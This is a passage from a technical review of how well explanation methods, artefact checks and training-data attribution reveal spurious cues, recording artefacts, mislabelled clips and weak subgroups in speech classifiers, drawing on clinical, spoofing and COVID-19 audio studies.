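A speech developer could easily run the random-weights test. If an explanation still highlights the opening silence after the developer randomizes a spoofing detector's weights, the explanation probably reflects the recording more than anything the detector learned.

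Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attributions reveal planted cues in X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To identify the models that relied on a cue, the researchers added it to images that a model had not assigned to the associated class. They classed the model as reliant if more than 85% of its answers changed to that class. A clean model changed its answer less than 10% of the time.

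Attributions usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also did so when it didn't. The researchers compared each attribution with a map that marked only the tag, scoring their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. With Integrated Gradients, the score was 0.67 for a bone-age model that relied on the tag and 0.46 for one that didn't. For dog-breed models, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, too close to show which model relied on the tag. A similar false alarm may have occurred in audio, where a cough received some importance even though the emotion classifier was trained without added coughs.

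A developer who doesn't know about the tag might also look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the attributions for those images would not have alerted anyone to the problem. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. In speech, compression and channel noise may be comparable to blur because they have no distinct place in a recording, but the researchers say it is unclear whether their results carry over to time-series data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

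### Whether people find the fault

A correct attribution helps with debugging only if someone can use it to find the fault. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images, predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One of the models had learned to rely on the background.

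With gradients and with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), the median rating was 4 for a model without faults and 2 for the model that used the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the attributions highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. They firmly rejected models with other faults, such as wrong training labels, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. A model that uses a shortcut often predicts correctly, so users would not have this warning.

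The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings for models that relied on such a cue.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
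| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user chose in advance. It was the only method that led participants to reject the faulty model, and only when they knew which cues to look for. The other explanations made participants less confident in the model but didn't persuade them to reject it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using attributions to confirm a suspected visible cue, by computing them for the associated output class on inputs that contain the cue.

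No comparable study of people debugging speech models seems to exist. In the closest study, *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), 20 people rated how well written explanations matched spoofed recordings. They knew every recording was spoofed and were not asked to find a fault in a model. *Listening with Attention* lists the lack of a user study among its limitations. In *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*, Wu (2025) objects that such studies are subjective and hard to reproduce.

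*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models for testing whether explanations help people debug models. The emotion dataset with added coughs could be one of these datasets, if the participants did not know about the coughs and a control group worked without explanations.

### Support by task and unit

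The evidence on speech covers a few tasks, and each study tests only part of what a developer needs to know.

| Task and unit | Agreement between seeds | Match with a known location |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, whole words masked | Acceptable | No data |
| Detecting one word, 100-millisecond segments | No data | Nearly perfect |
| Phonemes, short segments | No data | 40% to 86% ranked first |
| Gender or speaker, frames or words | Mostly low | No known location |
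| Emotion, 100-millisecond segments | No data | Good for planted coughs |

The evidence that attributions show what a speech model uses is strongest when the answer depends on a particular word or short sound and the explanation scores units of a similar size. There is little such evidence when the cues extend over the whole recording, as they do for a speaker's identity. Spoofing detection and clinical diagnosis probably involve both brief cues, such as a click, and cues spread across the recording, such as room noise or a hoarse voice. A developer who sees a highlighted click can cut it out and check whether the model's output changes, but low attribution scores across a recording are not evidence that the model ignores room noise.

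## Recording artefact or symptom: the clinical evidence

A correct attribution can still leave a developer unsure whether the model has learned a spurious cue. Suppose an attribution correctly shows that a classifier for Parkinson's disease relies on loudness. Parkinson's disease often makes the voice quieter, but a recording is also quieter when the speaker sits further from the microphone. Pauses are just as ambiguous, since either the patient or the interviewer may cause them. In ASVspoof, by contrast, researchers could trace the uneven silence to the way synthesis systems are built.

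The difficulty is partly one of arithmetic. Let m be a measured property of a recording, such as its loudness:

m = μ + d × ill + r × room + ε

Here "ill" is 1 for patients and 0 for healthy volunteers, and "room" is 1 for a clinic and 0 for a university laboratory. If every patient spoke in the clinic and every volunteer in the laboratory, the average difference between the groups is d + r. The data determine only this sum, so even a perfectly faithful attribution to m can't separate the effect of disease from that of the room. Separating them requires recordings in which illness and room vary separately, or parts of a recording that only one of them can affect. Clinical researchers have mostly used the second approach, training classifiers on the parts in which nobody speaks.

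### Alzheimer's disease in the silences of the Pitt recordings

The Pitt corpus is the largest public speech collection for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. In its main task, people describe a drawing of a kitchen scene to an interviewer. For *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 168 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and 99 healthy people. They kept one recording per person, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising a speaker from the training data.

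They used the transcript timestamps to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silence. They then joined the silent pieces end to end and fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the first 35 seconds of the result. The classifier therefore had no direct measure of how long each pause lasted, although shorter pauses leave more joins in those 35 seconds.

For comparison, they repeated the procedure on Mandarin recordings of the same task and on two challenge datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo. The challenge organisers made both from Pitt recordings after removing noise and evening out the volume. The table shows accuracy in percent.

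| Dataset | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| ADReSS | 80.7 | Not tested | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | Not tested | 61.3 |
| Pitt, denoised and normalised | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Mandarin, denoised and normalised | 80.7 | 74.8 | 58.8 |

In the original Pitt recordings, silence predicted the diagnosis better than speech did. For the last two rows, Liu and colleagues processed the recordings themselves, reducing steady background noise and scaling each recording to the same peak level. This removed most of the Pitt silence's advantage but hardly changed the Mandarin results, which suggests that the processing did not destroy useful evidence in the speech.

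The 63.1% for processed silence may be no better than always answering "Alzheimer's", which would be right for 168 of the 267 people (63%). In the Mandarin data, always answering "healthy" would be right for 173 of 293 people (59%). The Mandarin silence test used only 65 recordings, however, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A classifier trained on silence shows that the silence contains information about the label, but not whether a classifier trained on speech would pick up such information too. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 on the participants' speech alone and tested it on the interviewers' speech, labelling each interviewer with the diagnosis of the person they were interviewing. Accuracy was 83.1% on the Pitt corpus and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. Interviewers may speak more slowly or offer more prompts to someone with dementia, which could explain why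 the Mandarin result was slightly better than always giving the same answer. That explanation is less likely for the Pitt result, given how well the silence in those recordings predicts the diagnosis.

The effect does not depend on a large network. A classifier using 6,373 standard acoustic measurements of the silence reached 87.6% on the Pitt corpus and 55.5% on the Mandarin data. Liu and colleagues blame background noise and other recording conditions but do not identify the equipment or sessions responsible. Earlier results on the unprocessed recordings, including one of 94.2%, are therefore hard to interpret.

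### Dysarthria from non-speech segments

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which damage to the nervous system impairs control of the muscles used for speaking. The UA-Speech and TORGO datasets contain recordings of people with dysarthria and of control speakers. Both were designed for transcription research, where varied recording conditions can be an advantage, but many researchers have also used them to test dysarthria classifiers.

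Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, first estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of each recording. In UA-Speech, the average was 3.7 decibels for controls and −7.6 for dysarthric speakers. In TORGO, the averages were 2.1 and −4.0. These gaps could reflect either recording conditions or symptoms, since a weak voice lowers the ratio even when the room is the same.

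They then trained seven kinds of classifier on speech alone and on non-speech alone, testing on one speaker at a time and training on the others. The accuracies for five of them, in percent of speakers, were:

| Classifier | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, cepstral features | 81.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
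| Support vector machine, sparsity features | 94.0 | 96.4 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| Convolutional network | 95.2 | 97.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| Autoencoder-based network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, weights fixed | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

The wav2vec 2.0 model looks resistant to the shortcut when its weights are fixed, and Schu and colleagues suggest that this is because it was trained on a large amount of noisy speech. But the fixed model also failed on the speech itself. Labelling every speaker dysarthric would give 53.6% accuracy on UA-Speech, where 15 of the 28 speakers are patients. After fine-tuning, the model reached 97.6% on the UA-Speech non-speech segments but stayed at 57.8% on TORGO, which has much less training material.

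The "non-speech" segments may still contain sounds from the patient. Schu and colleagues found the boundaries with software that aligns a recording with its text, which may be less accurate on dysarthric speech, so breaths and slurred word endings could remain in these segments. However, remaining fragments of speech would not easily explain why classifiers did better on non-speech than on speech. On TORGO, the first four classifiers in the table scored 20 to 29 percentage points higher on non-speech.

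### Five corpora under one procedure

To find out how common the problem is, Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, applied the same tests to five collections:

- DAIC-WOZ, interviews with 275 people, some of them depressed
- TORGO
- Neurovoz, Spanish recordings of 54 people with Parkinson's disease and 58 controls
- MDVR-KCL, smartphone recordings of 16 people with Parkinson's disease and 21 controls
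- UCLASS, recordings of 128 people who stutter.

UCLASS has no control speakers, so for this corpus they predicted the recording site instead of a diagnosis.

For each corpus, they trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, the full recording, and the non-speech segments joined together, using both the original and noise-reduced audio. The first second contained no speech in about 85% of the TORGO and DAIC-WOZ recordings, but in only 10% of those in Neurovoz, so it mostly tests non-speech in TORGO and DAIC-WOZ and brief speech in Neurovoz.

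Every classifier was a gradient-boosted set of decision trees, which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Jouaiti and Ma trained it on about 80% of the speakers and tested it on the rest, using 88 acoustic measurements, 6,373 acoustic measurements or the internal features of wav2vec 2.0. Their scores for the wav2vec features are weighted F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

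| Corpus | Full | Non-speech | First second | Denoised full | Denoised non-speech | Denoised first second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| UCLASS (site) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| MDVR-KCL | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Neurovoz | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

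The TORGO scores support the suspicion of a shortcut, since non-speech segments scored as well as full recordings. The MDVR-KCL scores do not support it, because non-speech segments scored 0.46, about what guessing would give, compared with 0.74 for full recordings.

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence frequently performed as well as full audio or better. With the original audio, it did so in eight of the 15 combinations of corpus and feature set, all of them from TORGO, DAIC-WOZ and UCLASS. In the two Parkinson's corpora, silence never did better than full audio, although in Neurovoz it came within 0.01 with both sets of acoustic measurements. After noise reduction, silence matched or exceeded full audio in only three combinations, which fits the idea that background noise carried much of the information.

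Jouaiti and Ma also trained classifiers on the 88 measurements from the first second only and tested them on full recordings. The scores, with those from training on full recordings in parentheses, were 0.73 (0.82) on TORGO, 0.75 (0.75) on DAIC-WOZ, 0.84 (0.68) on UCLASS, 0.65 (0.74) on MDVR-KCL and 0.78 (0.69) on Neurovoz. They regard the two sets of scores as comparable, which is generous for TORGO and MDVR-KCL, where the score fell by 0.09. Most Neurovoz recordings contain speech in the first second, so the 0.78 there is little evidence about shortcuts.

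### Loudness on TORGO

Jouaiti and Ma calculated Shapley values for the TORGO classifiers that used the 88 measurements. Loudness features ranked highest. They could reflect the microphone's position, the recording level or the background noise, but dysarthria also affects how loudly people speak.

The next step was an intervention. They divided each recording by its root-mean-square level,

x′ₜ = xₜ / √[(1/N) × Σ xₜ²]

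where the sum runs over all N samples, so that every recording had the same average power. They then retrained the classifiers. The most important features on full recordings were now the variability of the first formant (a resonance of the vocal tract that changes with the position of the tongue and jaw) and of one cepstral coefficient. The scores hardly moved:

| Input | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
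|---|---|---|
| First second | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full recording | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Non-speech | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Removing the highlighted cue did not repair the dataset, but the attribution to loudness could still be correct. Like the spoofing detectors retrained on trimmed audio, the new classifiers may have switched to other cues.

Normalisation may also leave some of the loudness difference. If the program scales a whole recording before cutting out the pauses, the noise in the pauses will still be louder relative to the voice in recordings with a lower signal-to-noise ratio. Schu and colleagues found that this ratio differs between the two groups in TORGO. Scaling the pauses separately would make them equally loud, but a hum would still sound different from a hiss.

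Jouaiti and Ma infer from the change in important features between inputs that the classifiers do not rely on stable, clinically meaningful properties. That inference is weak for non-speech, because a recording without a voice has no formants to measure, so even a valid classifier would need different features. Variation in the first formant could also be a real sign of dysarthria, since it reflects articulation. The score of 0.92 on non-speech is stronger evidence, because recordings without speech contain little information about the disorder.

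### What the scores are worth

TORGO has 15 speakers. Jouaiti and Ma count seven with dysarthria and eight without, while *Enhancing Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Severity Classification with DSSCNet and Cross-Corpus Adaptation* (2025) gives the reverse. A 20% test set holds about three people. Each person made many recordings, so the score can take values such as 0.87 and 0.90, but it reflects only three voices and whatever equipment recorded them. A classifier that guessed at random once per speaker would get all three right one time in eight.

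The leave-one-speaker-out tests are stronger because every speaker is tested. The autoencoder-based network classified all the TORGO speakers correctly from non-speech in each of three training runs. Guessing would classify them all correctly in a single run less than once in 16,000 attempts. The two studies got different results for wav2vec 2.0 with fixed weights, which was near chance on TORGO non-speech in one and scored 0.90 in the other. They used different classifiers, recordings and splits, and the small test set alone could account for much of the gap.

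For DAIC-WOZ, the problem is the choice of measure. The F1 score of a class combines precision P (the share of the model's answers for that class that are right) and recall R (the share of the class that the model finds). Weighted F1 averages the classes in proportion to their size:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

weighted F1 = Σ (share of class c) × F1 of class c

Of the 275 participants, 209 are not depressed, a share of 0.76. A program that always answers "not depressed" has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1 for that class, and it never finds a depressed person. Its scores are

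F1 for "not depressed" = 2 × 0.76 × 1 / (0.76 + 1) = 0.864

F1 for "depressed" = 0

weighted F1 = 0.76 × 0.864 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.66

A program that ignores the recording and randomly answers "not depressed" 76% of the time scores about 0.64. Jouaiti and Ma report 18 scores for this corpus, ranging from 0.60 to 0.75. Seven are within 0.03 of the score for always giving the same answer, and five are below that range.

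A low score doesn't prove that a classifier learned nothing. This one was trained to give both classes equal weight, so it may detect more depressed people but also raise more false alarms, which can lower the weighted F1. The baseline also depends on who is in the test set. In the corpus's official test set, 39 of 56 people are not depressed, and always answering "not depressed" scores only 0.57. Without recall for each class, we can't tell whether the equal scores of 0.74 for silence and full interviews mean that both contain a little information or that neither contains much.

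The score of 0.89 for the UCLASS recording site has no such reference point, because Jouaiti and Ma do not give the number of recordings from each site. If the result is valid, it shows that a classifier can recognise a room. This could create a shortcut to a diagnosis only if patients and controls were recorded in different rooms.

### When symptoms decide who takes part

A cue can be a real effect of the disease and still inflate a classifier's score. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers tried to detect infection from coughs and voices. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found 93 papers that reported evidence that this was possible, 44 of them with an AUC or F1 above 0.90.

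The study collected recordings from 67,842 people in England who had taken a laboratory test, of whom 23,514 were positive. Each person coughed, exhaled sharply and read the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". When participants were randomly split into training and test sets, the best network had an AUC of 0.846 on recordings of the sentence.

Recruitment explains much of this result. Many participants had been tested because they felt ill, while others came from a survey that sampled the population at random. Infection and symptoms therefore both affected who joined the study, and the link between them was much closer among the participants than in the population:

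| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Any symptoms | 33.4% of participants | 17.5% of participants |
| No symptoms | 1.3% of participants | 47.8% of participants |

Classifying every participant with symptoms as infected would correctly identify 96% of the infected participants (33.4 out of 34.7) and correctly classify 73% of the others as uninfected (47.8 out of 65.3). The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two rates, so this rule's AUC is 0.85, as high as the network's.

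To remove this advantage, Coppock and colleagues built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. The two groups had equal numbers of people with each combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and six yes-or-no health items, including cough, sore throat and asthma. The network's AUC fell to 0.619 on this set. Also training it on matched participants raised the AUC only to 0.635.

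The matched test measures what the recording adds to facts that a questionnaire could supply. A cough caused by COVID-19 is a legitimate sign of the disease, but matching deliberately removes its contribution, so the lower figure is not the network's accuracy in every setting. In a simulated general population, where 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the AUC was 0.733 for audio, 0.757 for symptoms and demographic details, and 0.787 for both together.

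Even the remaining 0.619 may not come from the disease. In the 2022 preprint of the study, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. If a simpler classifier had been detecting signs specific to COVID-19, its AUC should have fallen to 0.50. It fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that background noise, unreported symptoms or some other unmeasured difference contributed. Coppock and colleagues consider these checks inconclusive.

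### Separating the room from the patient

The cleanest test for a recording artefact uses sound that the participant could not have affected, such as a few seconds recorded before they enter the room. If a classifier can predict the diagnosis from those seconds, the cue must come from how or when the recording was made. Pauses between words are less suitable because they can contain breathing, echoes of the voice and speech that the software missed.

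A dataset can still contain recording artefacts even if room noise doesn't predict the diagnosis. For example, a microphone that dulls high frequencies alters the voice even in a quiet room. Room noise also can't show whether pause length is a symptom. That would require knowing who caused the pause, and giving patients and controls the same instructions and prompts.

Recording both groups with the same equipment in the same place makes r in the equation above irrelevant, because the room no longer differs between them. Neurovoz followed such a protocol, yet classification from the non-speech segments of its original audio still scored between 0.65 and 0.71. With about 22 people in the test set, scores this far above guessing could be partly luck. Any effect that isn't luck means that either the recording conditions differed in some undocumented way or the pauses contained traces of the patients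 themselves.

Researchers can partly match existing recordings by giving both groups the same noise. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, add noise from a randomly chosen patient recording to each healthy recording, and the reverse. For a healthy recording y with speech power Pₕ, and noise n from a patient whose speech power is Pₚ, the new recording is

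y′ = y + √(Pₕ / Pₚ) × n

The square root makes the patient's noise as loud relative to the healthy voice as it was relative to the patient's voice.

They tested this on clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 controls, adding a different background noise to each group. With the noise 20 decibels below the speech, a convolutional network was 99.9% accurate on noisy test recordings but only 54.1% accurate on the clean originals. After they matched the training data using the exact noise, the figures were 70.5% and 68.3%, so the network no longer gained much from the noise. With noise estimated from the pauses, as it would be in practice, the figures were 76.3% and 67.4%, so some of the shortcut remained. Adding noise also can't correct for a microphone that changes the voice.

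Noise reduction is a less reliable way to match recordings. In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave each of four emotions its own background noise and then cleaned the recordings with speech-enhancement networks. With noise 10 decibels below the speech, a classifier trained and tested on the cleaned recordings reached 85.4%, while one trained and tested on speech without added noise reached only 59.3%. The cleaned recordings evidently still contained traces of the original noise, or new distortions that depended on it. This was emotion data, and the clinical studies used a simpler kind of noise reduction, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 82% on the processed Pitt recordings is free of artefacts. It may also help explain why denoised non-speech from MDVR-KCL scored 0.87 with the 6,373 measurements when the original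 non-speech had scored 0.52, though that test set held only seven or eight people.

Testing the model on data from another site is a further check, although a failure may also be due to differences in language, task or disease severity. If each site records both patients and controls, the researcher can compare people recorded in the same room and estimate d separately from r.

Testing a model at new locations does not reveal a bias that those locations share with the training data. The COVID-19 researchers built one test set from places, ethnic groups and first languages that they had kept out of training, and another from people who joined after November 2021. The AUC was 0.800 on the first and 0.818 on the second. People in both sets were recruited in the same way as those in the training data, and the AUC fell to 0.62 only when the researchers matched participants on symptoms and the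 other confounders.

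## Finding wrong labels and weak subgroups in speech data

A good recording can have a wrong label. The patients in the Pitt corpus were diagnosed with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease, so a few may have had something else. A transcript can omit a word or belong to the neighbouring sentence. In a speaker dataset built from interviews, a clip can carry the guest's name when the interviewer is talking. Files can break off before the last word or appear twice, and a clip that appears in both the training and test data makes the test too easy.

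Attributions to parts of a recording find such errors only indirectly. Suppose the command "turn up the heat" is labeled "decrease". A model trained on other clips predicts "increase", and a word-level attribution shows that it relied on "up". The label is probably wrong, but the mismatch between the prediction and the label is visible without the attribution. An attribution also can't highlight a word that is missing from a truncated file, and finding exact duplicates doesn't require one, because a program can compare the files.

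Averaging attributions over a dataset can also hint at wrong labels. Pastor and colleagues did this for Fluent Speech Commands, a set of spoken orders to a home assistant, and found that the word "pause" contributed to the answer "deactivate", as it should, but also to "decrease". They treat the link to "decrease" as the model's mistake, but inconsistent labels could produce the same pattern. Listening to the clips that contain "pause" would show which explanation is right.

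### Scoring the training clips

Training-data attribution scores whole training examples by their effect on a prediction. The obvious way to measure that effect is to remove one clip, retrain the model and compare, but 20,000 clips would require 20,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. If L(z) is the loss on clip z and n is the number of training clips, removing z changes the loss on a test clip z′ by about

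(1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) contains the derivative of the clip's loss with respect to each of the model's weights, so it describes how the clip affects the weights during training. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how strongly the data as a whole constrain the weights. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives more importance to the clip's effect on weights that the data constrain only weakly. If the result is positive, removing z would raise the loss on z′, so z was helpful. For a network with 90 million weights, H has about eight quadrillion entries, so programs have to approximate the product.

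*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduces TracIn, which needs no Hessian. A training step on z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on z′ by about η∇L(z)·∇L(z′). TracIn adds up this product over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ × ∇L(wₜ, z) · ∇L(wₜ, z′)

Here wₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t. To look for wrong labels, a developer computes a clip's self-influence by using the same clip as both z and z′. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this works because other examples support a correctly labelled example, so the model would fit it anyway, but the model has to adjust specifically to fit a mislabelled one.

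A detector with a single weight w shows the effect. It gives each clip a score x for how much it sounds like the word "yes", and the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The label y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − y) × x. Clips A and B both contain a clear "yes" with x = 2, but B is wrongly labeled "no". Training on the rest of the data has raised w to 0.5 at the first checkpoint and 1 at the second, and the learning rate is 0.1.

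| | Clip A, labelled "yes" | Clip B, labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at w = 0.5 | −0.54 | 1.46 |
| Gradient at w = 1 | −0.24 | 1.76 |
| Self-influence (TracIn) | 0.035 | 0.52 |
| Loss at w = 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The self-influence of the mislabelled clip is 15 times as high as that of the other clip. With influence functions at w = 1, the ratio is 55, because H is the same for both clips and only the squared gradients differ. TracIn also gives B an influence of −0.12 on A, which means training on B made the detector worse at recognising A.

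Suppose clip C is correctly labeled "yes", but the speaker's accent is so unfamiliar to the detector that x = −2. Its gradients are 1.46 and 1.76, the same as B's, so its loss and self-influence also match. No ranking based on these numbers can distinguish the wrong label from the unfamiliar voice, so someone has to listen to both clips.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers usually test these rankings by deliberately mislabeling some of the data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) flipped a random 10% of the labels in a spam classification dataset, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the highest training loss or choosing emails at random. The TracIn experiments also changed 10% of labels, but to the wrong class with the highest probability under a trained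 model, which is probably closer to the mistakes people make.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that checking 20% of the examples in a corrupted version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was enough to find over 80% of the wrong labels. How much work this saves depends on how common errors are. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a ranking this good means that 40 of every 100 checked examples have a wrong label. If 1% are wrong, only four in 100 do.

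Some evidence suggests that the corrections help. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that, in a set of small photographs, fixing the errors found with TracIn improved test accuracy more than fixing those found with other methods after the same number of checks. It also notes that the approach assumes wrong labels are few and not systematic. If a transcription team always writes the same word incorrectly, the model learns the error from many examples, so each wrong transcript has low self-influence. The same is true of copies of one mislabelled clip.

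Planted errors also let researchers tune a method against labels they know are wrong. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), dividing each self-influence score by the sum of the highest scores worked best when the sum covered the top 10 examples for one image network and the top 100 for another. A developer searching for real errors doesn't know which labels are wrong, so they would have to check a sample by hand before making that comparison.

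Errors in transcripts can also be hard to find because one wrong word may sit in a long, otherwise correct sentence. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) extends influence functions to individual spans of written text. In its example, a model mistakes an organisation for a place, and the method retrieves the training sentence in which an organisation was labelled as a place. A similar method might find the wrong word in a transcript, but a speech model would first need an alignment between the words and the audio.

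### Cheaper ways to rank clips

Ranking clips by loss takes one run of the model per clip and no gradients. The model should not have trained on the clips it scores, because a large network can memorise a wrong label and give that clip a loss close to zero. Developers therefore split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others.

Confident learning uses the same held-out predictions but allows for classes on which the model is generally more or less certain. For each class j, it computes a threshold

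tⱼ = average of p(j | x) over the clips with label j

and flags a clip with label i if p(j | x) is at least tⱼ for some other class j. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". A clip labelled "yes" to which the model gives a 65% probability of "no" exceeds the threshold for "no", so confident learning flags it. A clip labelled "no" with an 85% probability of "yes" stays below 0.9 and passes. Ranking by loss would put them in the opposite order, with losses of 1.05 and 1.90.

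For transcripts, a developer can run a second recogniser and compute the word error rate (WER) between its output and the existing transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the transcript. The type of disagreement can also help identify the problem. For example, if a file breaks off early, the recogniser's output is missing the last words of the transcript. However, a recogniser trained on the same corpus may repeat the errors in its transcripts, and any recogniser may fail on an unfamiliar accent.

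The tests with planted errors used emails and images, and there is much less evidence from speech. *Model-centric data selection* (2024) took two Hungarian speech datasets, discarded the recordings that were hard for a model to recognise, and retrained the model on the rest. In relative terms, the WER fell by up to 2.5% and the character error rate by up to 3%, so a WER of 20% would fall to 19.5% at best. These results do not show how many of the discarded recordings had wrong transcripts, since some may have been noisy or, like clip C, unusual.

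To test these methods on speech data, researchers would need listeners to check a random sample of the flagged recordings. They would also need to compare retraining on corrected transcripts with retraining after discarding the same recordings, and after discarding an equal number at random. Without such tests on Speech Commands, VoxCeleb or the large transcription corpora, the success rates on digits and emails are a poor guide to how many errors a speech team would find.

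*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes a method that repeats misclassified training examples several times instead of discarding them, so that the final model learns more from groups the initial model served poorly. Repeating a mislabeled recording would reinforce the error, but discarding recordings of a rare accent would make the model worse for people who speak with it.

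Discarding hard clips could also strengthen a shortcut. If a spoofing detector uses a keypad tone to identify replays, the few genuine recordings with a tone have a high loss and look like labelling errors. Discarding them removes the examples that could teach the detector to ignore the tone. The replayed recordings with a tone have a low loss and a low self-influence, so neither ranking flags them.

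### Searching for weak subgroups

When a model does badly on many similar recordings, it is more useful to describe what they have in common than to rank them individually. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Subgroup Performance In End-to-End Speech Models*, describe each recording by the speaker's age and gender, the number of words, the speaking rate, the duration, the amount of silence and the command. They sort the numerical properties into low, medium and high. A subgroup is any combination of these values, and its divergence is

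Δ(S) = accuracy on subgroup S − accuracy on the whole dataset

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties. The search program, DivExplorer, therefore considers only subgroups above a minimum size, here 3% of the recordings. If a combination is too rare, so is every narrower version of it, and the program can skip them all. Because of this limit, the search can miss a small group of speakers for whom the model performs very badly.

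The large version of wav2vec 2.0 was 93.2% accurate on the test set of Fluent Speech Commands, but only 74.8% accurate on the subgroup of recordings in which men aged 22 to 40 spoke fast, named no location and left a lot of silence. The gap is statistically significant by the researchers' test, which treats the recordings as independent. But the whole test set comes from 10 speakers, so the subgroup may contain only one or two men, and the problem could be their voices or microphones.

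Koudounas and colleagues also found that the large version of wav2vec 2.0 was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the base version overall, but did worse on 32% of the subgroups. For men who gave "activate" commands slowly, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 75.8%. Switching from the base version to HuBERT, another speech network, improved performance on 97% of the subgroups.

### Collecting data for the weakest groups

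If people can describe a subgroup, they can collect recordings for it. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Data Acquisition For End-to-End Speech Model Improvement*, simulated this by setting aside 20% of the training data as a pool of recordings to acquire. They found the weakest subgroups on a validation set and dropped any that was a narrower version of another with almost the same divergence. Then they retrained the model with every recording in the pool from the worst K subgroups.

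*Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to emotion recognition and transcription. The table gives the results for K = 2, with accuracy (%) for the first three datasets and WER (%) for LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

| Dataset | No new data | Random recordings | Recordings the model got wrong | Weakest two subgroups | Whole pool |
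|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands | 91.58 | 92.56 | 95.71 | 96.55 | 93.42 |
| ITALIC (Italian commands) | 73.79 | 75.32 | 77.14 | 77.40 | 75.71 |
| IEMOCAP (emotion) | 63.80 | 65.91 | 68.19 | 68.45 | 67.15 |
| LibriSpeech (WER) | 8.05 | 7.14 | 6.32 | 6.31 | 6.31 |

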